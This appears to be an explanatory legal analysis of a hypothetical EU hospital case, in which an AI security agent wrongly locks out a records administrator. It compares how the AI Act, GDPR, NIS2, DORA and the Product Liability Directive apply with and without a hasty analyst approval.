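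Suppose the administrator of a large EU hospital's patient-records system logs in from a hotel abroad at 6:30 on a Monday morning. A SOC agent wrongly classifies the login as the use of a stolen password and disables her account. Eleven new doctors start that day, and only she can activate their access. They can't open patient records until an analyst restores her account at 10:30, and the hospital postpones two operations.

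In a second version of the case, the agent sends a request to an on-call analyst, who reads its two-line summary and clicks "approve" after four seconds. The next table compares the two versions.

| Law | Agent acts alone | Analyst clicks "approve" |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk duties | Probably none, even after 2027 | No change |
| AI Act, AI literacy | Support the SOC staff's AI literacy | No change |
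| GDPR, Article 22 | Probably doesn't apply to a four-hour lockout | No change; a longer lockout could still count as automated |
| GDPR, data breaches | May have to notify within 72 hours | No change |
| NIS2 | Report if the disruption was severe; show that precautions were reasonable | Same deadlines, but the approval process is also open to scrutiny |
| DORA | Doesn't apply to hospitals | No change |

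The agent that disabled the administrator's account probably isn't high-risk, because healthcare isn't among the infrastructure sectors in Annex III and the hospital uses the agent only for security. The agent also isn't part of a medical device, where the answer could be different. The European Commission notes that the cyber security exclusion applies only to critical infrastructure, so an AI security component in an infusion pump may be high-risk if its failure could endanger a patient.

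The relevant person under Article 22 is the administrator, because the agent's decision was about her. Losing her account for a morning was a nuisance but probably not a significant effect. If the hospital had kept her suspended for a month while it investigated, the effect could have been significant, and a four-second approval would have been poor evidence of human involvement.

The greater harm was to the patients. The GDPR protects the availability of personal data as well as its secrecy, and the EU's data protection authorities have warned that even a temporary loss of access to medical records can put patients at risk. The hospital must therefore assess whether the incident was a personal data breach and, if so, notify the data protection authority within 72 hours unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. It must also decide whether the disruption was severe enough to report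 under NIS2.

An analyst's approval could still affect what a regulator investigates. If the agent acted alone, the regulator would look at why the hospital allowed it to disable an account that nobody else could cover. If an analyst approved the request, the regulator could also ask why the summary left out the doctors' start date and how many requests the analyst had handled that night. The analyst's employer might start disciplinary proceedings, but the hospital would still have its duties to the regulators.

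National law governs most compensation claims and usually makes employers liable for mistakes their staff make at work, so a patient injured by the delay would most obviously claim against the hospital. Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product, the patient could also claim against the agent's manufacturer if the agent was defective and was placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive compensates only individuals, so the hospital would have to rely on its contract to recover the cost of the postponed operations.
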